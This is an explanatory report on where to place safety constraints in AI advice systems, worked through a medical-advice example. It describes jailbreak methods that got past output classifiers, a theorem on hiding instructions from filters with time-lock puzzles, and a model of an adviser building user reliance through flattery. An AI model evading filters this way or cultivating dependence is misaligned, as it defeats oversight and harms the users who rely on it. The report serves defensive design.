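# Where to Place a Safety Constraint in an AI Advice System: Filters, Interface Rules, Task Definitions and Architecture

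## What an AI advice system is and the places a constraint can sit

An AI advice system uses a language model to answer people's questions about decisions they face, such as whether a pain needs a doctor or how to invest a pension. Some are general chatbots, and others are assistants that a hospital, bank or law firm offers to its clients. Health questions alone account for much of the use. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that roughly 230 million people a week discuss their health with ChatGPT. Usually one organisation, the developer, trains the model, and another, the deployer, builds and runs a service on it.

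Deployers want to prevent an AI advice system from ever giving certain answers. A constraint is a rule about what the system must never do, or must always do, whatever the user asks. Deciding where to put a constraint is harder than writing it. It can go in a filter on messages, a rule in the user interface, the definition of the task, or the structure of the system.

The running example is the constraint that a patient-facing assistant must not give individualised medical advice. The definition comes from a Google paper, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes g-AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients before a physician decides the case. Under this definition, individualised medical advice is either a diagnosis that fits the patient's own situation and is based on interpreting their symptoms, history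 or test results, or a management recommendation tailored to the patient. Management covers treatments, drugs, lifestyle changes, tests, referrals and other interventions. General information about a disease falls outside the definition.

In their study, a physician working under the same rule broke it with a closing remark. At the end of a consultation about anti-epileptic medication in pregnancy, the physician told the patient, played by an actor, that blood work was on order and that it was important to adjust the dose. This broke the rule because the test and the dose change were meant for one person. g-AMIE kept to the rule when a patient asked whether the trouble could be cancer, replying, "I can't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at this time". Some statements are harder to classify. g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would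 be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation and arguably just history-taking. Three medical students independently labelled 1,309 turns of earlier dialogues against the definition, and their agreement was 80%.

### The path of one message

Suppose a patient types that her stomach has burned after meals for two months, and asks whether it is an ulcer and what she should take. Such requests are common. Chen and colleagues sorted the logs of a chatbot at a hospital in Sichuan and found that 66.7% of patient messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or a cause. Most messages therefore asked for something that the example constraint forbids.

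Her message may first go through an input filter, a separate rule or model that checks the message and passes, blocks or changes it. If the filter blocks the message, she gets a fixed text and the model never runs. Otherwise, the system places her message after the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. Many systems also fetch documents at this point, such as passages from a clinical guideline or the patient's record. The model reads all of this and writes a candidate reply. An output filter then checks the reply, and in some systems a professional must also approve it before the display shows it to her.

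| Stage | What happens to the message | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Input screen | A filter passes, blocks or changes what the patient wrote | Interface |
| System prompt | The model reads what the service is for and what is out of scope | Task |
| Retrieved documents | The system gives the model the records and guidelines it may use | Architecture |
| Model | The model writes a candidate reply | None of the three; the developer's training acts here |
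| Output filter | A filter passes, blocks or rewrites the reply | Interface |
| Display | The patient sees the reply, with any notices around it | Interface |
| Human review | A professional approves, edits or holds the text before release | Architecture |

Few systems have every stage. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the common arrangement as a prompt filter, then the model, then an output filter, where the filters have to decide quickly from a fairly shallow reading while the model can reason at length. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one such filter, sorts messages into those blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, and answered. The patient may not be able to tell the first three apart, but the deployer needs to, because over-refusal (declining a request that the system should have answered) needs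 a different fix depending on where it arose.

Checking incoming messages also catches different things from checking replies. In the Sichuan logs, patients mentioned general medication in 11.4% of turns, while the chatbot raised it in 58.9% of its replies. A filter that looked for medication questions in incoming messages would have missed most of the conversations in which medication came up.

g-AMIE has an unusually complete path. A dialogue agent conducts the interview under instructions that change with the phase of the conversation. A guardrail agent screens every reply and, where it finds advice, revises the reply, up to three times per turn. When the interview ends, another agent writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, plus a draft message to the patient. A physician reviews both, edits them, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up. So the patient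 receives two kinds of text by two routes: the chat replies pass a filter and no physician, and the diagnosis and plan pass a physician.

### The same constraint at each level

The interface level is the boundary where messages enter and leave: the filters on messages, and what the user sees or can enter. Written there, the example constraint might run: *If a reply names a diagnosis or a management step for this patient, do not show it; show the standard referral to a clinician.*

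At the task level sits the definition of what the system is for, which requests are in scope and what counts as a finished answer. Here the constraint becomes part of a job description: *Your task is to collect the patient's history for the physician. Requests for a diagnosis or a treatment are out of scope. The interview is finished when the patient has confirmed your summary.*

The architecture level is the division of the system into parts, what each part can reach, and what must happen before text is released to the user. A version for this level: *Diagnoses and plans go only into the case note. Nothing from the note reaches the patient until a physician has signed it.*

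These three sentences set quite different constraints. Under the interface version, the forbidden text may already exist, so someone or something has to recognise it. The task version describes work that doesn't include diagnosis, and it depends on the model keeping to that description. The architecture version fixes the route advice takes to the patient, with hardly any mention of wording, and it fails when advice arrives another way, such as in a stray remark in the chat.

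A little notation shows how the levels combine. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) treats a safe system as a model plus a guard model. For a question *x* the model writes reply *y* with probability *p(y|x)*; the guard labels the pair safe (*s* = 1) with probability *p(s=1|x,y)*; and the system substitutes a fixed refusal for anything the guard labels unsafe. If *B* is the set of replies that breach the constraint, it follows that

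$$P(\text{the patient sees a breach}) = \sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid x)\, p(s=1 \mid x, y).$$

A better task definition reduces the first factor, and a better filter reduces the second. In a hypothetical case where the model breaches in one reply out of 20 and the filter lets through one breach in 10, one patient in 200 sees a breach. The same sum taken over harmless replies, with *s* = 0 in place of *s* = 1, gives the rate at which the filter wrongly withholds answers. A physician's signature adds a third factor, but only for text that goes to the physician.

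The pass rate in this multiplication has to be the filter's rate on the breaches that the model still writes after reading its instructions. Good instructions probably remove the blatant breaches first ("you have an ulcer") and leave remarks like the one about the blood pressure log, which a filter is most likely to misjudge. A deployer who measures the two factors separately, on easy examples, will then underestimate how many breaches reach users.

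### Specifying a constraint and enforcing it

Specifying a constraint means stating it, and enforcing it means making it hold in the running system. This happens at an enforcement point, where a component checks the constraint and acts on the result. Writing "never give a diagnosis" into a system prompt specifies a constraint but leaves the model as its only enforcement point, though people who do this often feel they have enforced it too.

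*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in software design. Working at CSIRO, the Australian research agency, Xu and colleagues helped partners in education, healthcare and local-government auditing adapt generic AI systems to their fields. They write that a constraint can guide what the system produces, set a boundary that some mechanism enforces, or supply a criterion for checking the result, and that one constraint can do several of these jobs at once. They conclude that putting a constraint into the model's context is not always enough to ensure that the output satisfies it. Three projects cannot establish how often this fails, but they show that the jobs can be handled separately in practice. In the healthcare project, clinical guidelines informed the care plan, and an independent evaluator then assessed the reasoning behind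 it. Xu and colleagues also separate hard constraints, which must hold, from soft ones, which leave room for discretion. The ban on individualised advice is a hard constraint, so it needs more than guidance to the model.

Vedadi and colleagues take the same view because worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model tuned to be helpful may give one. Their dialogue agent has explicit instructions to avoid individualised advice, but they call instruction-following alone "an insufficient safeguard". They therefore also put the definition of such advice, with numerous examples, in the guardrail agent's prompt. The task level defines the constraint for the dialogue agent, and the interface level enforces it as far as the guardrail agent can recognise advice. The architecture enforces it for the final message, because the system sends a diagnosis only if a physician has authorised it.

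An enforcement point can also work with almost no specification. A step that requires a physician's signature needs no written definition of advice, because the physician supplies the judgement. Automatic enforcement can't rely on that judgement. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), which concerns AI agents that take actions, argues that a filter placed after generation has to anticipate every possible violation. It proposes confining the agent to a formally defined safe set instead, so that unsafe actions have zero probability before anything is generated. This is attractive for actions that can be listed and described exactly. However, "a recommendation tailored to this patient's needs" is far from being formally defined if three medical students with a detailed rubric agree on it only 80% of the time.

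### Constraints that arrive with the model

The table has no level for training, the stage at which a developer can build a constraint into the model before the deployer writes anything. Chen and colleagues report that, under the OpenAI guidelines in force during their mid-2025 experiment, models were to provide medical information without definitive advice and refer users to licensed professionals. Thezvi's commentary on that year's edition, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rule as "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which is close to the running example.

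The same list marks the rule as "developer level". In OpenAI's documents, "developer" means whoever builds the application (OpenAI, 2024), called the deployer above. OpenAI ranks instructions from the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then those from the application builder, then those from the user, so a deployer can lift a developer-level rule but a user cannot. A deployer usually cannot retrain the model to follow the rule more consistently or to change what the rule covers. The deployer's remaining options are to choose another model or to design the rest of the system around the current one.

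In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue on mathematical grounds that filters outside the model cannot by themselves make it safe. If they are right, the deployer depends on the developer's training, whether or not the deployer has examined that training.

### Why advice is a special case

The harm from an AI advice system comes from its words and from what people do after reading them. An engineer can prevent an AI agent's worst outcomes by removing its tools for moving money or deleting files, but an advice system has no such tools to remove.

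The clearest measurement comes from the Sichuan hospital, which offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with participating physicians. A startup had built the chatbot by adapting a general-purpose model for healthcare, and its screen prominently reminded users that it did not replace professional advice. The chatbot could only talk, so any effect on prescriptions or tests had to come through a conversation between a patient and a physician. Only 17% of the patients with access used it. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that access lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic testing by 2.7 points, from 23%. For patients who used the chatbot when offered it, they estimate a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in testing.

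Other evidence is more mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites earlier work in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it, but those are self-reports. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, found that people follow a recommendation partially and selectively. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on a donation decision, although participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones. Most people can consult their own values when deciding whether to donate. A patient with an unexplained pain has much less to go on, and I expect advice to have more influence there, so a deployer of a medical assistant should plan for users who act on what they read.

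In the Sichuan study, the chatbot recommended antibiotics without a caution in 7.8% of the replies that mentioned them, and diagnostic tests without a caution in 94.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to guardrails from training that protect against legal liability, since a bad drug recommendation can end in a lawsuit and an unnecessary test rarely does. Their experiment randomised access to the chatbot, not the guardrails, so this explanation is plausible but remains an inference. Under the Google definition, recommending a test to a particular patient breaches the constraint just as recommending a drug does. A deployer who relied on the model's training to enforce the constraint in the running example would have got only the half that covers medication, and more patients would have gone for tests.

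## Filters that check messages going in and coming out

Filters check a model's inputs and outputs at the interface level without changing the model, so a deployer who cannot retrain the model can still use them. A filter can be as simple as a word list or as complex as a second language model.

### How a filter reaches a decision

Keyword rules are the simplest filters. A rule might block any reply in which a drug name appears next to a number of milligrams. It takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can work out afterwards why it blocked a reply. But it would have missed the physician in the Google study who told a patient it was important to adjust the dose, because the remark contains no drug name or number. It would also block a leaflet that lists the same standard dose of paracetamol for everybody. Rules suit things with a fixed form. Slack, the workplace messaging company, filters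 web addresses to prevent phishing and validates the format of AI output, and uses separate content filters for things like hate speech.

A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from labelled examples to return a score that can be read as the probability that a message breaches the constraint. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the written definition in its prompt and returns a verdict. The guardrail agent in g-AMIE is a judge model. A judge needs no training data, so it can be used as soon as the definition is written, but this often means running a large model on every message. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared the two approaches in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a judge in three ways: with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning,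 and with 32 worked examples. Their classifiers, trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more attacks than any of the three judges, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

The classifier supplies a score, and the filter acts when that score is above a threshold the deployer chooses.

Timing is a separate choice. A filter that waits for the finished reply has the most to go on, but the patient looks at an empty screen in the meantime. Chat services usually show text as the model produces it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier to estimate, after every token, whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. Write $s_t$ for the score after token $t$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. The filter stops the reply at the first token where $s_t > \tau$, so a reply of $T$ tokens gets through whole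 only if

$$\max_{t \le T} s_t \le \tau.$$

The maximum is a strict test, because one stray high score ends a long harmless reply. Anthropic's later system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that an isolated spike no longer counts. Even with smoothing, if the breach is a single clause such as "you have an ulcer", the patient may have read most of it before the filter acts. A deployer with short replies and a strict constraint probably does better to check the finished answer before showing it. The system also has to stop the reply once the classifier flags it. During Anthropic's public test, the output classifier correctly flagged content, but an implementation error at the enforcement point let participants receive up to 128 more tokens.

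When a filter flags a message, the system can block it and show a fixed text. It can also rewrite the message, which keeps the conversation going but produces new text that needs its own check. Or it can pass the request to another model, such as one with narrower instructions, so that a wrongly flagged user still gets some answer. Slack, for example, may modify or block both requests and generated content. If someone asks its assistant to name their most unproductive colleague, the assistant declines and may suggest a different question.

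Slack also lets each customer's administrators choose how much to filter. The default setting targets prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and illegal activity. The maximum setting also targets the profiling of individual employees, and a third setting turns the content filters off but keeps the other protections on. Slack says it offers the looser options because filters can block legitimate work, such as searching for security information.

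### Where to set the threshold

Take an invented service with 100,000 conversations a day, of which 2%, or 2,000, seek advice that the constraint forbids. The filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 98,000. It stops 1,900 conversations that it should stop, misses 100, and blocks 980 that contain nothing forbidden. Only about 66% of its 2,880 blocks are correct, so one blocked user in three has a legitimate complaint. In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations seeks forbidden advice, and the filter catches a share $r$ of these and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the rest, then

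$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A lower threshold raises $r$ and $f$ together. The two outer rows below use invented but plausible values for the same filter.

| Threshold | Caught | Wrongly blocked | Forbidden requests missed | Harmless conversations blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (lenient) | 80% | 0.1% | 400 | 98 | 94% |
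| Middle | 95% | 1% | 100 | 980 | 66% |
| Low (strict) | 99% | 5% | 20 | 4,900 | 29% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one adds about three wrongful blocks for each extra forbidden request the filter stops, while moving from the middle to the strict one adds 49. A deployer who thinks a missed request does as much harm as ten wrongful blocks should therefore choose the middle setting, and one who thinks it does as much harm as a hundred should choose the strict one. If the scores are well calibrated (20% of messages that score 0.2 are breaches), the deployer should block a message when its score exceeds $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of wrongful blocks that does as much harm as one miss. For $k = 10$ the threshold is about 0.09, far below the 0.5 that people tend to choose.

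The 2% share of forbidden requests matters as much as the quality of the filter. At the Sichuan hospital, the share was about two thirds. If the same filter screened 100,000 of that hospital's incoming patient messages, more than 99% of its blocks would be correct, but it would miss over 3,300 forbidden requests and block about 64% of all messages, too many for the service to be workable. Where most users ask for the forbidden thing, the deployer has to let the question in and filter the reply.

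### The best measured filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of these filters. The tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where forbidden requests are presumably very rare. The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging requests that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Anthropic's researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and someone without expertise needs dependable answers about nearly all of them.

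The first version dates from January 2025. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits listing common medications but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example questions and answers for each category. The researchers then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

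Testers of a prototype filter could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten test questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a usable product.

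In a rerun of a sample of the testers' prompts, the classifiers provided most of the protection. Against a model without safety training, 16% of the prompts succeeded. Safety training alone reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many testers had reworded the questions until they asked for little that was harmful.

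An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, even though its training had not covered those kinds of attack. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic has since replaced this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past it: splitting a harmful request across harmless text, and disguising the reply so that it makes sense only when read with the question. A classifier that reads only the output is unlikely to catch the second. The new design uses an exchange classifier, which scores the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. This made the filter harder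 to beat but increased its compute use by 50%, so Anthropic added a first stage that uses less compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model computes internally while it writes. Since the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score and the classifier's score with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

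In the tests, paid attackers tried to get answers to eight questions. In the table, a serious hole is an attack that got answers to more than five of these questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious holes found | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
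| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe (final system) | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their rebuild of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of that gain came before the new architecture. The robustness figures are based on very few events. If serious vulnerabilities appeared at random at the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield one or none about 12% of the time, and at the plain cascade's rate about 48% of the time. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the version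 before it. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the plain cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A medical or financial deployer should expect worse figures than these. Instructions for making a nerve agent look unlike nearly everything else people ask a chatbot for, but individualised medical advice looks very much like general medical information, so almost all of a patient-facing assistant's traffic is near the boundary between forbidden and harmless requests. The errors in Anthropic's tests cluster near that boundary. Besides the extra refusals in chemistry, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

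### What one message leaves out

A filter checks only the text it is given, but whether that text is safe can depend on who reads it. Suppose the patient whose stomach burns after meals returns a week later, in a new conversation, and asks what people usually take for back pain. A reply that lists ibuprofen is general information, and a filter built on the Google definition should pass it. It is a bad suggestion for her, because ibuprofen can make an ulcer worse. Neither the question nor the reply mentions her stomach symptoms, so a better classifier would not help unless the system also gave it her record. The deployer would then have to decide what the filter may read, which is a question about architecture.

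Advice can also accumulate over several turns. A patient asks how ulcers differ from acid reflux, then which of the two gets worse after eating, then how doctors usually treat that one. Each answer could come from a textbook, but together they amount to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. She may not be trying to get around the filter, since worried people ask questions in this order. Attackers do the same deliberately. Sharma and colleagues report that their testers' techniques included escalating gradually over many turns and splitting a task into innocent parts. An exchange classifier partly solves this by checking each reply in the context of the conversation. However, it has to process more text as the conversation grows, and it loses that context when the user opens a new one.

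### Influence that grows over a relationship

A filter would have a third blind spot even if it judged every message perfectly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who repeatedly consults the same AI adviser, such as a driver asking for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later could not find the way alone, even though no single instruction did any damage.

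In the model, $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. With probability $1-\varepsilon_t$ the person does what they would have done anyway, which moves their situation $x$ according to $T_0$. With probability $\varepsilon_t$ they act as the message $m_t$ directs, according to $D$. The chance that they end up in situation $x'$ is therefore the chance without any adviser plus a correction in proportion to their reliance:

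$$P(x_{t+1}=x') = T_0(x' \mid x_t) + \varepsilon_t\,\big[D(x' \mid x_t, m_t) - T_0(x' \mid x_t)\big].$$

The messages themselves change the reliance:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades, and $\eta(m_t)$ measures how much a message builds it. Flattering or dependence-building messages have a high $\eta$. Growth slows as $\varepsilon$ nears 1 because less independent behaviour is left to convert. With $\eta = 0.01$ and no fading, one message raises the share from zero to only 1%, but a hundred in a row raise it to 63%.

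A check could also limit how far each message shifts what the person does next. At reliance $\varepsilon_t$, a message can shift behaviour by at most $\varepsilon_t$, so if the permitted shift equals the current level of reliance, the check can never trigger, whatever the adviser writes. Setting a different fixed limit doesn't solve the problem, because a message can build reliance without shifting behaviour, by recommending exactly what the person was already going to do.

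Whether an adviser gains by building reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. Oberman assumes that the adviser maximises the user's approval and that users who rely on it approve more, by $\alpha$ per unit of $\varepsilon$. A reliance-building message is slightly less useful than a plain answer and costs $c$ in approval now. With no fading, and with later rounds discounted by a factor $\gamma$ each, such a message in the first round of a session of $\tau$ rounds pays off if

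$$\alpha\eta\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1}) > c.$$

His worked example sets $\alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$, $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. In a session of 15 rounds, the left side is 0.097, so the best policy is to answer plainly every time. With 16 rounds, it is 0.102, and building reliance becomes worthwhile. The extra round changes the adviser's behavior even though its objective stays the same, and a test of single replies would not reveal this.

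Two other safeguards do better in the model, but each covers only part of the problem. A cap on $\varepsilon$, enforced from outside the conversation, limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but the adviser may still have an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. Wiping the adviser's influence every few rounds removes that incentive if sessions are short enough, but the adviser can still steer a very trusting user a long way within one session. Neither safeguard reverses what the person has already done on the adviser's suggestion, and both lose some of the benefits of memory and continuity.

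The numbers 15 and 16 follow from parameters that Oberman chose for illustration, and they are not a recommended session length. In his simplified model, reliance grows with the manner of the messages but never with the quality of the advice, and the person can only comply with the adviser or ignore it, not use the advice to form a better plan of their own. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that looks for flattery directly. Such a filter might work against crude cases, but it would have trouble with messages that each move reliance by 1%, and it would have to distinguish them from ordinary friendliness.

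Usage data support one of Oberman's assumptions but cannot yet test the rest. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. (Mrinank Sharma is also the first author of the 2025 classifier paper.) Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on healthcare and wellness, both fields where people seek advice, compared with less than 1% on software development.

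In their usage study, Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This fits the assumption that reliance leads to approval, although the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained reply. Ratings were below average where users had visibly acted on the assistant's words and regretted it. Potential for distorted beliefs mostly escalated during a conversation, as the user sought confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user built on it. The other two kinds of potential mostly stayed level.

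The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow one person over months, which is what $\varepsilon$ stands for. Their ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels. Even so, the healthcare figure shows how hard this harm would be to filter. Blocking one health conversation in 20 would be drastic when those users are, on average, more satisfied than the rest.

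### What the intractability result proves

Ball and colleagues show that a filter can fail even on text it can read in full, because it has too little computing power. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals when in use. They argue that the first assumption is reasonable because a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could simply replace the model.

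Ball and colleagues' main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a source of harmful prompts and a model for which no fast filter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to open. Opening one means starting with a number $r$ and squaring it $t$ times in sequence to find $r^{2^t} \bmod n$. Whoever made the puzzle knows the prime factors of $n$ and has a shortcut. Any ordinary prompt could be worded in many ways, and the construction uses the choice of wording to carry a locked message. A fast filter cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from a harmless one, but the model recovers the locked message from the wording, spends the time needed to open it, and acts on what it finds.

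Other theorems extend this result to much more powerful filters, which fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key. A filter that rewrites prompts also fails if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) survives its edits. For outputs, there are a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can separate harmful replies from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

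These theorems show only that such models exist. The model behind a given medical assistant may not be one, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, and cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum, in which thieves took more than 60 million dollars through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. That warning is fair for anyone who must withstand skilled attackers or who suspects the model itself, but it has little bearing on a patient who types a plain question. The theorems give no failure rate for ordinary use, and a filter that catches 95% of plain requests still catches them whether or not an undetectable request is possible.

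The output theorem has even less force for advice like that in the running example, because a diagnosis has to be legible to the patient, and a filter can read anything the patient can. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their result matters where the harm lies in distant consequences, as in their example of a business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients. The harm in financial advice may often be of this kind.

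Anthropic's final system also falls outside one of the theorems' assumptions, because its first stage reads the guarded model's internal activity and the filters in the theorems cannot. This is consistent with the result, and with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that a system has to use the model's internals to judge harm.

### The guardrail metaphor and the case for filters

People often call filters guardrails. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper titled *AI Guardrails*, asks whether the concept is over-simplistic and proposes drawing on safety engineering for more specific and detailed strategies of risk control. The criticism applies well to advice systems. Unlike a crash barrier, which stands at a known drop and works the same way for every car, a filter estimates whether a message should be blocked, and in the invented example it lets 100 forbidden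 requests through every day. Saying that an assistant has guardrails leaves out what a safety engineer would want to know: which hazard the filter is for (say, a patient with a bleeding ulcer who reads that her symptoms sound minor), how often it misses that particular case, and what happens when it does.

Filters are practical partly because they are quick to change. When a new kind of forbidden answer appears, a deployer who uses a judge model can edit the definition of what is forbidden. Sharma and colleagues point out that they can revise their classifier's constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the guarded model. A deployer can also test a filter separately and keep it when the supplier changes the model. The filter may make different mistakes from the model, and the rerun of the testers' prompts suggests that this benefit can be large, since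 safety training alone stopped few of the attacks that the classifiers caught.

The cheapest of Anthropic's filters, a linear probe, has only part of that independence. It works only for the model whose activity it reads, so someone has to retrain it for each new model, and building it requires access to the model's internals. A hospital that rents its model through an online interface doesn't have that access. It can pay more per message for a judge or a separate classifier, or rely on whatever probe the developer has installed, which will probably target weapons rather than stray remarks about a dose.

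## Warnings, forms and refusals in the user interface

A hospital that cannot reach the model's internals still controls its own screen. It can print a notice above the text box, replace the box with a form, ask users their age, or choose the words of a refusal. These rules act on the person and leave the text alone, which limits what they can do for a constraint on content. The chance that a patient follows forbidden advice is a product:

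$$P(\text{she acts on a breach}) = P(\text{she sees a breach}) \times P(\text{she acts on it} \mid \text{she sees it}).$$

An output filter reduces how often the assistant gives forbidden advice, while a disclaimer can reduce only how often patients act on it. In the earlier hypothetical, one patient in 200 saw a breach. If a notice persuaded half of those patients to ask a doctor before acting, it would halve the number who act on forbidden advice. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the assistant would still give individualised advice to one patient in 200.

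### Disclaimers in medical answers

Models used to add medical disclaimers to their answers fairly often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. (This is Sonali Sharma, not the Mrinank Sharma of the filter studies.) They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor didn't count. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 produced none.

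The decline is less smooth than those averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Flash contributed most to the 2024 figure, adding disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. The researchers also queried the models through their APIs, so they would have missed any fixed notice that a company displays under its chat window.

The number of disclaimers is a poor guide to how cautious the advice is. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5% of answers about medication safety. Yet the Sichuan hospital's chatbot was careful about medication. The two studies tested different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is plausible. A reply can begin "I am not a doctor" and still break the constraint by telling the patient that she has an ulcer, while a reply without a disclaimer can comply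 by listing the symptoms that need urgent care in anybody.

Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). The constraint in the running example forbids even correct diagnoses, so greater accuracy would not justify fewer disclaimers there. It might if the purpose of a disclaimer were to warn of error.

Few studies have directly tested whether disclaimers reduce reliance, and the most recent, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), is weak. In this study by a high-school student, 52 people rated short passages on finance, medicine and AI, each with no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, with no significant effect of placement. But the 3.12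 was for passages with no disclaimer. Since people reported moderate influence from something they had not seen, the ratings are poor evidence of influence.

Todkar also reports that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Disclaimers could plausibly increase trust in this way, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on them, but the evidence is a few comments from people who never had to act on the advice.

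In the Sichuan experiment, which measured behaviour, the chatbot influenced prescriptions and tests despite the prominent disclaimer on its screen. Every user saw the disclaimer, so the experiment can't show how much more influence the chatbot would have had without it.

### MyCity and its warnings

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The following March, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the bot had wrongly said bosses could take workers' tips and landlords could discriminate by source of income. The bot also told businesses they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

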